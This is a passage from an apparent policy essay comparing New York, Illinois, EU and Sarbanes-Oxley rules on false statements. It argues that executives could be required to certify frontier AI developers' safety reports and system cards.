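New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, prohibits false or misleading statements, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original maximums were $10 million and $30 million. Unlike California, New York has given a new state office the power to write detailed rules, so its requirements could become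 more specific without new legislation.

### Illinois's compulsory audits

Akerman, a law firm, says that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that developers follow their frameworks. Illinois tried to fill this gap with SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported, the Daily Herald reported. The governor signed it in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law takes effect in January 2027 but that large developers do not need an audit until 2028. Illinois uses the same scale of fines as New York and likewise leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

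The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's ban on false statements, with the same good-faith exemption. Auditors must check each year that developers comply with the section containing the ban, so they would have good reason to compare a system card with the evidence behind it. They can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material they reasonably need. At the hypothetical company, that could include the logs of all forty runs.

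The developer and the auditor must not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as did the Indian factories whose auditors understated pollution. It is also unclear whether a commercial partnership, such as Accenture's with Anthropic, would count as a financial interest.

The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over them. The developer must publish a redacted version within 30 days and send it to the state. The act does not require the developer to give its directors the full report, so a safety committee would have to ask for it. The lead auditor must sign the report to certify the results, but no officer of the developer has to sign a comparable certification.

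### Europe's code of practice

The EU's approach relies more on reports to a regulator. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to give the European Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each such model, and to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They also promise to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, managing and independently checking risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed this chapter, while Meta declined to sign the code.

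Signing is voluntary and the code has no penalties of its own, but the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks the act's rules on these models, or that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. The fine again falls on the company, and can reach 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

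The American fines are tiny compared with the revenue a company could lose by delaying a model. The hypothetical company would lose $300 million by delaying its model for six weeks. A $1 million fine is less than four hours of the model's revenue, so lying would be cheaper than waiting even if the company were certain to be caught. The attorney general might count several violations in one system card, but would need 300 to match the cost of the delay. The EU's maximum fine would exceed $300 million for any company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue. A fined company may also lose customers or face lawsuits, which could worry its officers more than the fine itself.

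### Certifying the accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to personally certify each quarterly and annual report. Each must state that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have told the auditors and the audit committee about any fraud involving management. An officer who knowingly signs a false certification can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the offense was willful.

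| | Rule on statements | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or the framework | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | Company |
| New York RAISE Act | No false or misleading statements | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same ban as California, plus a yearly outside audit | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | Company |
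| EU AI Act and code of practice | Safety reports to the AI Office; no misleading answers to its formal requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Company |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Officers certify quarterly and annual reports | SEC and Justice Department | $5 million and 20 years in prison | Officers who sign |

A listed developer's officers certify its whole annual report, not only the accounts. If the report falsely stated that every model had passed its safety tests, the chief executive could be personally liable, provided that the error mattered to investors. These rules now apply to Anthropic and SpaceX as well as Meta and Alphabet, but not yet to OpenAI. They do not cover a system card that a company publishes only on its website.

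### Whether signatures changed behavior

The fraud at the hospital company HealthSouth shows both the value and the limits of requiring executives to sign certificates. Weston Smith, the finance chief, says he at first resisted signing the company's first certificate in August 2002, but then agreed. He went to prosecutors the following March and pleaded guilty. His boss, Richard Scrushy, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification, and a jury acquitted him. Smith seems to have feared the requirement more than Scrushy did, and the fraud continued for several months after both had signed.

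Accounts became more cautious after 2002. Lobo and Zhou (2006) compared companies' reports before and after officers had to certify them, and found that companies later recognized losses sooner and made fewer accounting choices that raised profits. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) also found less manipulation through accounting choices, but found that companies more often changed their operations to reach a profit target, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Such changes can harm a company, but they do not require an officer to certify a false entry.

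Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007) studied the first round of sworn statements, which the SEC demanded from more than 900 large companies in the summer of 2002. Share prices reacted no differently when officers signed on time than when they did not. Investors may have thought the signatures worthless, or they may already have known which companies to distrust.

None of these studies isolates the effect of certification. The same act strengthened audit committees, created a regulator for auditors and required companies to test their financial controls, and the collapses of Enron and WorldCom had also made companies more careful. Certification may have contributed to more cautious accounting, but the evidence doesn't show how much.

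### A certificate for safety reports

A certificate would give a head of safety the same reason to refuse a false report that a finance chief has, which is the threat of prison. It would also give the chief executive a reason to ask how testers chose which runs to exclude. If a report were false, prosecutors would have a definite statement by a named person, which they lacked in the General Motors case.

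American food and drug law goes further than certification because it can hold a responsible executive liable for unsafe products without proof that they knew of the problem. Paul Kruse, Blue Bell's former chief executive, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2023 and agreed to pay a $100,000 fine, after a jury failed to reach a verdict on more serious charges. A criminal record might deter the head of a large AI developer, although a fine of that size would do little to deter them.

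The main objection is that safety testing has no equivalent of accounting rules, so two competent testers could disagree about the four runs without either lying. An officer who could go to prison over such a judgment might publish less, or have lawyers make every sentence too vague to be false. The officer might also run fewer tests instead of misreporting the results, following the pattern that Cohen and colleagues found in accounting.

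A certificate can also shift blame downward. Many companies responded to Sarbanes-Oxley by having lower-level managers sign similar statements for their superiors to rely on. At the hypothetical company, the tester might have to certify the 22% figure, and the chief executive could then truthfully claim to have trusted it. If only the head of safety signed, that person might become a scapegoat.

An officer can certify that the system card lists every run, explains every exclusion and reports any disagreement among the advisers about whether the model crossed a threshold, though nobody can certify that the model is safe. If a company ran 40 attacks and reported 36, the false statement would be as easy to judge as a false sales figure. A rule requiring this certification would leave officers free to make difficult judgments, as long as readers could see how they made them.

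Requiring both the chief executive and the head of safety to sign a safety certificate would make it harder for either to blame the other. Both might still sign a false certificate, since the SEC often named the chief executive and the finance chief together in the fraud cases that COSO studied. The certificate would therefore work best if someone else, such as the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, could check it against the logs.
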